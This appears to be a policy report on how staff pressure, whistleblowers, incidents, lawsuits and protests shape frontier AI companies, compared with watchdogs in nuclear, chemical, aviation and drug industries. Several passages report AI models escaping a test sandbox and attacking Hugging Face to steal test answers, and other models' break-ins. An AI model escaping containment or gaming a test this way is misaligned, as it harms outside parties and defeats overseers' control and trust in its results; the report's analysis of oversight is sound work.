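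OpenAI had other reasons to drop the terms. Its lawyers may have doubted that they would hold up in court, and the leaders of the Superalignment team had resigned that same week, so the company needed to calm its staff. But it acted only once journalists had the story, and Sayidali and colleagues say the law gave Kokotajlo little protection, so press coverage almost certainly determined the timing. OpenAI also gave up little, since by Altman's account it had never enforced the terms.

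### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and the risks the signatories feared weren't yet illegal. California's SB 53 now meets some of the signatories' four demands.

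| What the signatories asked for | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks | A ban on contracts that stop covered staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities |
| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | A duty on large developers to provide an anonymous channel |
| Freedom to criticise the company to regulators and the public | Protection for reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to the public |
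| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | Nothing equivalent |

The law's protection is narrower than it appears in the table. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The law covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on making chips run faster and happens to see an alarming test result may have no protection.

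It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to SB 53. SB 1047 was already before California's legislature when the letter appeared, and the governor's experts recommended whistleblower protection a year later. The signatories probably helped by showing legislators that the problem was real, but the law might well have included some protection without them.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people and more kinds of warning. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would also protect contractors and former employees. They could report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public, even if the company had broken no other law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut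 that a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November.

Even under a good law, employees have difficulty proving retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. SB 53 might not have helped her anyway, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover harm to individual children.

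### A letter and a resignation

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools.

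So many executives supported the letter that it was hardly a staff revolt. But *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that 267 of the 1,134 first-day signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some employees evidently thought it risky or unwise to sign publicly even a statement their own bosses supported.

OpenAI slowed some of its training within weeks, but more likely because of the Hugging Face attack and its tests of Astra than because of the letter. The signatories had asked Washington for a way to slow all the companies together, and by early December it had not clearly provided one. The White House Accord in September dealt with controls and audits at each company instead.

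Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early training of new models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In a post on X, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He urged researchers at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions, and suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The post had over 115 million views by the next day.

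Coxon was credible partly because leaving cost him money. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Because he was warning about where the race would lead rather than reporting misconduct, a law that protects people who report violations would have done little for him. He was also difficult to dismiss as a disgruntled newcomer because a senior colleague supported him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet.

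Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. But Amodei had already signed the July letter and may have been drafting his essay for weeks. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a Senate bill from that week as "revived", so at least part of that effort predates Coxon's post. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said legislation couldn't be rushed.

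### What staff can and can't force

Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution, as Altman's return in 2023 showed. Researchers who are hard to replace have leverage over their company, but they may use it to protect a launch or a share sale as readily as to protect a safety team.

Two cases at Google show how much a contract's terms can affect whether employee protests work. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles ruling out AI for weapons. Staff have also protested for years against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government, but so far they haven't ended it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a 2026 study of disputes over AI systems, notes that the Nimbus contract bars the companies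 from halting services because of boycott pressure. Either Google or its customer had anticipated the tactic that worked in 2018. The 2018 victory didn't last, since Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in 2025.

Public cases may understate what employees achieve, because a researcher who persuades her manager to drop a dangerous project leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which looks at why organisations abandon AI systems, notes that people are less likely to publish evidence about systems that never materialise.

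### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Nolan reports that it had told law enforcement before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

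A wave of inquiries and bills followed, but several of the efforts that people associate with the attack had begun earlier.

| Effort | When it began | Before or after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Federal whistleblower bill | May 2025 | Before |
| Draft federal bill with audits and incident reports | June 2026 | Before |
| House bill on reporting dangerous capabilities | 25 June 2026 | Before |
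| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of AI companies | Not public | Before, according to Axios |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Two days after |
| House Democrats' questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | By mid-August 2026 | After |
| Reports on the attack by METR and Redwood Research | Late August 2026 | After |
| Stop Rogue AI Act and a Senate inquiry into OpenAI | 9 September 2026 | After |

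Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes the June draft, which already included independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers the reporting bill. The FTC's investigation looked like a response to the attack because the agency confirmed it only at the end of September. It is doubtful that even the Kill Switch Act was a response, since its sponsors probably had a draft before 21 July and California's SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement two years earlier.

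The attack's effect on OpenAI is easier to establish. Altman said it had forced the company to pause training and called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman had reasons to look responsible after an embarrassment, but OpenAI did hold back valuable work, and no campaigner had won anything comparable.

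The attack also influenced legislators, but less decisively. The Stop Rogue AI Act's sponsors cited it. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all". California's governor responded with his September order, and Australia's government promised a regulator after a separate intrusion into Medicare. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support in Congress. He may be right, but the two came only seven weeks apart and Coxon cited the attack, so their effects are impossible to separate. Congress had still passed nothing by early December.

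### Scorecards and lawsuits

Groups such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade companies in the hope that a bad score will embarrass them into improving. Clear cases of a frontier developer changing a policy because of its score are hard to find. Many safety frameworks have improved, but the scores may not be the reason, since California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and rivals copy one another. The evidence would be more convincing if, soon after the scores were published, a company fixed the items on which it had scored badly but left equally weak, ungraded practices alone.

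Lawsuits have more force because a court can order a company to act. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They wanted parental controls, among other things, and OpenAI introduced some the following month. OpenAI may have been planning them already, and regulators and journalists were asking similar questions, but the suit probably led the company to release the controls sooner.

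Lawsuits work less well for catastrophic risk. A plaintiff normally needs to have suffered harm, so people generally can't sue over a pandemic before it happens. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring didn't have to show that anyone had been harmed, but their authority came from supervising a charity's assets, and few AI developers have a charity.

### Protests and hunger strikes

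In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Thousands signed, including Musk, but no frontier developer announced such a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company within months.

Activists later tried hunger strikes. In 2025, Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to protest against the race towards AGI, and Michael Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that one-day protests don't put enough pressure on a company. Neither company stopped its work. Hassabis endorsed slower development a year later, but the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's essay are more plausible reasons than the hunger strikes.

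Protests against AI have since spread, including in India, Britain and France, but it is often unclear what the protesters want. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes posters showing killer robots and surveillance cameras alongside figures on how much water chatbots use. A company can't satisfy a crowd whose members want different things, but it can easily address the simplest complaint and claim to have satisfied them.

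Research on whether AI protests work is scarce. In 2023, *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* found no significant research on the question and examined European protests against genetically modified food instead. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI protest since, so most of the useful evidence comes from other movements.

### Does a radical group help a moderate one?

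Some campaigners worry that extreme protesters will discredit everyone concerned about AI, while others hope the extremists will make moderate groups look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both ideas in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. Depending on the version, the first group had a moderate or a radical agenda, and it used peaceful tactics or tactics such as damaging property. In the climate experiment, for example, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

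| Average support for the moderate group | Other group used radical tactics | Other group used peaceful tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.25 | 5.01 |
| Climate experiment | 73.15 | 69.31 |

The two experiments used different scales, but the gain was small in both, at about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group itself fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics. A radical agenda did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment. Support for the movement's wider aims didn't fall.

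If this carries over to AI, a group that peacefully demands a permanent ban on superintelligence won't do much to make a group that wants audits look moderate. Blockades or sabotage might, but that isn't a good argument for them. Simpson and colleagues warn that their design probably favoured a positive result, because participants read about both groups within minutes of each other. In real life, people may forget which group did what, and opponents can claim that the two are the same. Transformer reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over an alleged threat by an activist linked to Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but a hostile politician could still use such a threat against either group.

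Other experiments had mixed results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. But *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) reports a study in which people disliked extreme climate protesters and still became more concerned about climate change. In both experiments in *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, public support depended on how much people identified with the activists. Nobody has tested whether AI is closer to animal rights or to climate change in this respect.

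Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, think Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades raised the profile of home insulation and helped moderate groups win policy changes. But energy prices were also rising sharply in Britain at the time, which would have made insulation popular even without the blockades.

### Broad support, weak votes

Most people in the available surveys want AI regulated. Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. The figures match a 2025 Gallup survey in which people chose between keeping safety and data-security rules, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Wiblin also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In Britain, when the Ada Lovelace Institute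 asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023.

None of these questions measures how much people care. Respondents give up nothing by choosing safety over speed on a survey, and a legislator can't tell from that answer whether they would change their votes. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs and substantial demand for government intervention, but AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in any of the three countries.

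If 240,000 of a district's 300,000 voters favour a safety law, but only 1% of those supporters would switch candidates over it, their support puts 2,400 votes at stake. An industry-funded advertising campaign that moves 5,000 votes, perhaps by attacking the legislator over taxes, is a bigger threat to her. She could therefore vote against the law even though she and 80% of her voters favour it.

PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its arguments but told the group that she could not act without public support. PauseAI therefore wants to build a constituency that will vote and campaign on AI. Critics such as the writer Anton Leicht fear that a mass movement would simplify the issue and push misguided proposals. Both views are reasonable, because 2,400 determined voters may get a law passed without knowing whether its audit rules are sound.

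Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason people voted against the Republicans in 2026. If so, AI matters more to voters than it did, but they are still more likely to judge a new member of Congress on three or four other issues. Wide public support may matter most after an incident, when legislators briefly pay attention and can vote for a bill without fearing much opposition from their constituents.

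### Which evidence is strongest?

The ranking below concerns how well the evidence shows that a kind of pressure changed something, not how desirable it is.

| Rank | Pressure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff confronting their own company over a specific decision | Altman's return; OpenAI's exit agreements | Staff may want less caution, and some concessions are cheap |
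| 2 | Serious incidents | OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | The effect on laws is harder to isolate |
| 3 | Legal action | The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI | It needs a victim or an unusual legal power |
| 4 | Staff appeals to government | Attention in Congress after Coxon's resignation | The Hugging Face attack explains much of it |
| 5 | Public opinion | Large majorities for regulation | Few people vote on it |
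| 6 | Scorecards, protests and hunger strikes | Small effects in experiments on other movements | No clear case at a frontier developer |

The kinds of pressure at the top of the list are there partly because their effects are easy to measure. When OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, a few directors could agree at once, and everyone could see whether they had. A protest that slowly changes what voters expect might matter more, but its effect would be almost impossible to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

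### Can pressure make companies more secretive?

A company that publishes bad news about its models invites inquiries, lawsuits and hostile headlines, so it may publish less. The Next Web argues that regulators and reporters know what they know about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI disclosed it. If Congress punishes OpenAI for the disclosure, the next company may keep quiet. In 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect". He blamed the growing influence of the communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish.

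The argument depends on what happens to companies that hide incidents. Suppose a developer loses 30 if it discloses an incident, and 100 if it hides the incident and somebody finds out. It does better to disclose whenever the chance of discovery is above 30%. If angry politicians raise the loss from disclosure to 100 as well, the developer does better to hide any incident that might stay hidden. If they instead raise the penalty for concealment to 300 and leave the loss from disclosure at 30, it does better to disclose whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%.

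OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack secret, because Hugging Face had found the intrusion first. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when scrutiny was already intense, so pressure doesn't always silence companies. Pressure is more likely to silence them when an incident happens entirely on a developer's own computers and harms no outsider. Then the public depends on the company's honesty or on an employee willing to report the incident, and California legally protects that employee only if managing such risks is part of her job.

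## How did other hazardous industries get their watchdogs?

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to concede more than any campaign had, and accidents have often had the same effect in older industries. The watchdogs that followed range from a regulator that must approve every product to a code of conduct with no one checking compliance. They also differ in who could later weaken them.

| Watchdog | What prompted it | Who created it | Who could weaken it |
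|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 1975 | Complaints that its predecessor favoured the industry | Congress | Congress |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), 1979 | The Three Mile Island accident | The companies that run reactors | The same companies, at the risk of losing their insurance |
| Responsible Care, for chemicals, 1989 in the US | The Bhopal disaster and falling public trust | The industry's trade association | The association |
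| Boeing staff who certify aircraft for the government, under a 2005 rule | A shortage of government engineers | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The FAA, Congress, or Boeing managers |
| Review of medicines before sale, 1938 and 1962 | Two drug disasters | Congress | Congress |

### A regulator for nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted American nuclear power during the industry's first decades. In the 1960s, critics attacked federal safety agencies as too secretive and too friendly to the industries they regulated, according to Wellock (2017), the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which made the new NRC responsible for licensing and safety.

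The split gave safety officials a single job, but they still overlooked some kinds of accident. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC had required companies to analyse accidents in which one component failed, but at Three Mile Island several things went wrong together.

The NRC then commissioned research on how to judge a plant's management as well as its equipment. The industry resisted such "intrusive" inspection, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to the industry's own institute, INPO, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). So INPO served partly to keep the government out, like the voluntary measures in Maxwell and colleagues' model. It still became probably the most admired example of an industry policing itself.

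### How INPO got its force

The standard account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), whose title describes the companies' position after the accident. Suppose a careful company believes that a careless one has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would close every reactor in the country and cost the careful company $2 billion. The careful company's expected loss is $20 million a year. If lending the careless company some engineers for $3 million would halve the risk, and so cut that expected loss by $10 million a year, the careful company should lend them, even though the two companies are unrelated.

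The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, reinforced this. The blogger Jack Devanney points out that it made the plants "the effective insurers of each other", because every other reactor owner has to contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the owner's insurance.

Peer inspection turned this shared interest into pressure on individual plants. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the official US report on the Deepwater Horizon blowout, describes the inspections as of 2010. About 20 inspectors visited each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing their report.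 INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Its budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in private and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting, and a plant that got a 5 had to shut down. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one nuclear executive says in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

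Bad grades also cost companies money, because the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, could see the grades and charged poorly rated sites more. No company had tried to leave INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer an equivalent system of oversight, and would probably have faced a vote on whether to insure it at all.

INPO still needed the regulator to deal with the worst case. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping during their shifts. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer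 pressure alone had achieved little in more than two years, but it worked once the owner could no longer sell electricity from the plant.

By 2010, American plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the rate of radiation accidents had fallen by a factor of six. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators had gained experience. Since every operator joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critical report by the campaign group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing at 62 or more plants. The public couldn't use INPO's grades to judge whether critics were right, because INPO showed them only to the companies and, on a visit, to the insurer.

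### What happened without inspectors

The chemical industry had a similar reason to cooperate. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the US trade association adopted the Responsible Care code, which had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes arise only in industries that people think are unsafe or can't control themselves.

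Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. A company could satisfy the code on reducing waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member | Inspectors from INPO and other companies | The member itself, once a year |
| What a bad result brings | Questions from other chief executives, higher premiums, and sometimes a report to the NRC | An offer of help |
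| Expulsion | Would put the plant's insurance at risk | Possible on paper, but the association had never used it |

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. King and Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant's releases with the level expected for its size and line of business, then examined whether members, who numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996, improved faster than other companies.

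Members did not improve faster than other companies, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members had also started out dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, which fits the suspicion that some joined to deflect criticism.

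The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Without the comparison with non-members, the association could have presented that fall as its own achievement. It may still deserve a little of the credit, since its programme may have drawn public attention to non-members and pushed them to clean up. King and Lenox measured routine pollution, not accidents, so their data might not show it if members became better at preventing another Bhopal. The version of the programme they studied also lacked the mandatory compliance and auditing that Basta, writing in the trade press, describes in a later version.

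In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep promises to police themselves, using data on US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. If dirtier companies are the most eager to join self-policing programs, as in the chemical industry, these programs attract the companies they are least able to reform.

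The finding about threats seems to conflict with the history of INPO, which a frightened industry set up in nine months. The two may be compatible, because an industry's fear for its future differs from an official's threat to penalize one site. If the finding applies to AI, it gives reason to doubt the promises Anthropic made in June 2026 while export controls kept Fable 5 off the market. Close inspection afterwards could still make Anthropic more likely to keep them.

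### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

In aviation, the regulator had the legal power it needed, since no airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. But the FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because it can't hire enough engineers. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Until 2005 the FAA appointed the manufacturers' employees one by one, but a new rule then let approved companies, including Boeing, choose and manage them.

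In 2011 the Oil Spill Commission cited aviation's company-paid engineers, alongside INPO, as examples of how industries police themselves. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood Boeing's MCAS software well enough to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and FAA specialists received incomplete information scattered across documents. The panel also found signs that Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had faced undue pressure.

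The House transportation committee went further in September 2020, finding that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing's own analysis classed as potentially catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play MCAS down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model.

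Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound overall and that the government should improve it rather than abandon it. Defenders of delegation could point out that flying had become much safer over decades in which company engineers did much of the certification work. That December, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to resume approving the individuals who do this work, and banned managers from interfering with them.

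Delegation may have failed over MCAS because the people checking the aircraft worked for Boeing, which wanted to sell it. INPO's visiting inspectors also worked for the industry, but never for the company they were inspecting, so that company's managers had no say over their promotion.

### Two drug disasters

In American drug regulation, a disaster helped pass a proposal that was already waiting. A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. In 1937 the Massengill company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The 1906 law did not require safety tests, and the FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

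Congress passed the new law in 1938. It required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it, a requirement largely added after the deaths. This requirement was fairly weak, because a company could start selling if the FDA didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days.

The second reform followed a disaster that the United States mostly avoided. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its evidence was inadequate. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry, but his bill was losing its strongest provisions in committee. After newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed a tougher version within three months. Companies now had to prove that a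 drug worked, not only that it was safe, and the FDA had to approve it before sale.

Requiring proof that a drug works would have done little to prevent thalidomide's harm, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. Congress adopted that requirement because Kefauver had already proposed it. It dropped his measures to lower drug prices, which the industry strongly opposed. The disaster gave legislators a reason to act, but earlier work had largely determined what they could pass.

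The FDA has much less power after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Companies had agreed to carry out 85 further studies of these drugs, but five years later they had completed only 26.

### What the cases have in common

Most of these watchdogs were created after a disaster, but a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission without one. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history, but the reforms fell well short of what investigators wanted. The agency that policed offshore safety had also collected the revenue from drilling, and the Interior Department moved these functions into separate offices. The commission that investigated the blowout wanted a new, independent safety agency, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*,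 but Congress never created one.

The commission also wanted an oil-industry equivalent of INPO, and said the American Petroleum Institute must not run it, because the institute lobbied for the industry and had a record of opposing safety rules. The institute set up its own programme anyway. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear-industry blog, quotes the institute's promise of independent auditing. Oil companies had money and a damaged reputation, as reactor operators had in 1979, but they used many different technologies and feared showing them to competitors.

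A plan prepared in advance clearly helped in medicines, but the US Navy managed without one. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a safety system called SUBSAFE in 54 days, and it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. But the Navy didn't need a vote in Congress or the agreement of competitors, and a ready-made plan matters more when many people have to consent.

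SUBSAFE is also the best example of an effective watchdog inside the organisation it oversees. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has accepted, and a third office enforces the safety rules. All three are part of the Navy. A company could copy this structure, but unlike the Navy, it would face pressure from shareholders and from rivals trying to release similar products first.

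Shared reputation seems to be the most overrated condition. It gave each chemical company a reason to want the others to improve, but also a reason to let them pay for the improvements. The same owner can behave differently under different schemes. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, runs nuclear plants that INPO inspects. It also stored coal ash when electric utilities had a voluntary plan for handling it and the federal environmental regulator had stepped back. In 2008 one of its ash dams collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry. Inspection and the threat of a shutdown explain the difference more plausibly than the company's culture does.

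Separating safety regulation from industry promotion is good practice, but its effects are hard to measure. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry responsible for energy supply until the 2011 Fukushima disaster. France did not make its regulator fully independent until 2006, decades after building most of its reactors, and it never had an accident on that scale. Devanney defends the conflict of interest because it helped both countries build reactors quickly. Three Mile Island showed that a separate regulator can also miss a danger.

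### Where the comparison with AI is weak

INPO had 26 member companies, so a small industry can police itself. Self-regulation would be harder for AI companies because they compete with each other. Most American reactor owners were regulated local monopolies in INPO's early years, so one lost nothing by teaching another to run a plant safely. But if Anthropic's engineers inspected an unreleased OpenAI model, they would learn things that could help Anthropic compete with OpenAI. Competition law also restricts what rivals may agree on. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes adapting the supervised self-regulation of American brokers. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. He notes that each would have outsized political influence, though a government agency could watch a dozen companies closely.

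A bigger difference is that AI models change faster than nuclear plants. INPO inspected a plant every 24 months, and the plant was much the same each time. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release six or seven in that time. Peach Bottom's executives kept their jobs for more than three years after INPO's first reports. An AI company that resisted for as long could have replaced all its models several times.

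The hazards of AI are also less clear than those of drugs. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, how to measure the damage, and roughly how often to expect it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can yet list everything that might go wrong with AI, let alone estimate how likely it is. Tests tend to cover what people have already imagined. Regulators tested American financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, for example, but not against a severe enough fall in house prices. The product is also harder to define. A drug keeps its chemical structure after approval, whereas a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. A failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but thieves could copy and use a model that its developer decided not to release.

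Finally, all these industries learned from disasters small enough for society to survive and write new rules. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people, and Three Mile Island killed nobody directly. AI may also produce useful warnings, and the Hugging Face attack was one. But people tend to fix the failure they have just seen. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress and the oil companies made tankers safer and prepared for tanker spills, but gave too little thought to deepwater wells. An AI agent's escape from a test will likewise lead to stronger test environments, but it reveals little about whether another model could help someone start a pandemic. If the first clear evidence of that danger is a pandemic, reforms will come too late for its victims.

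Near misses might partly make up for the lack of small accidents. INPO sends the lessons of its inspections to every operator with the plant's name removed, so companies can learn from a failure without embarrassing the company that reported it. AI developers could share near misses this way, including alarming results from tests that harmed nobody. The nuclear case suggests that a regulator should still receive reports of serious near misses with the names attached.

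## What step-by-step routes to a regulator have been proposed?

Nuclear operators set up INPO only after a reactor partly melted down, though they did so within nine months. Since 2023, company leaders, scholars and officials have proposed ways to establish a regulator for frontier AI without waiting for such an accident. Most of their plans start with something developers already accept and add mandatory requirements later.

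Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body funded mainly by industry, and the US Treasury has worked on a similar plan. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for rules modelled on those for aircraft, under which the government could block a release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating their models one by one. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments license private verifiers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung and co-authors, 2023) considers licensing the models themselves.

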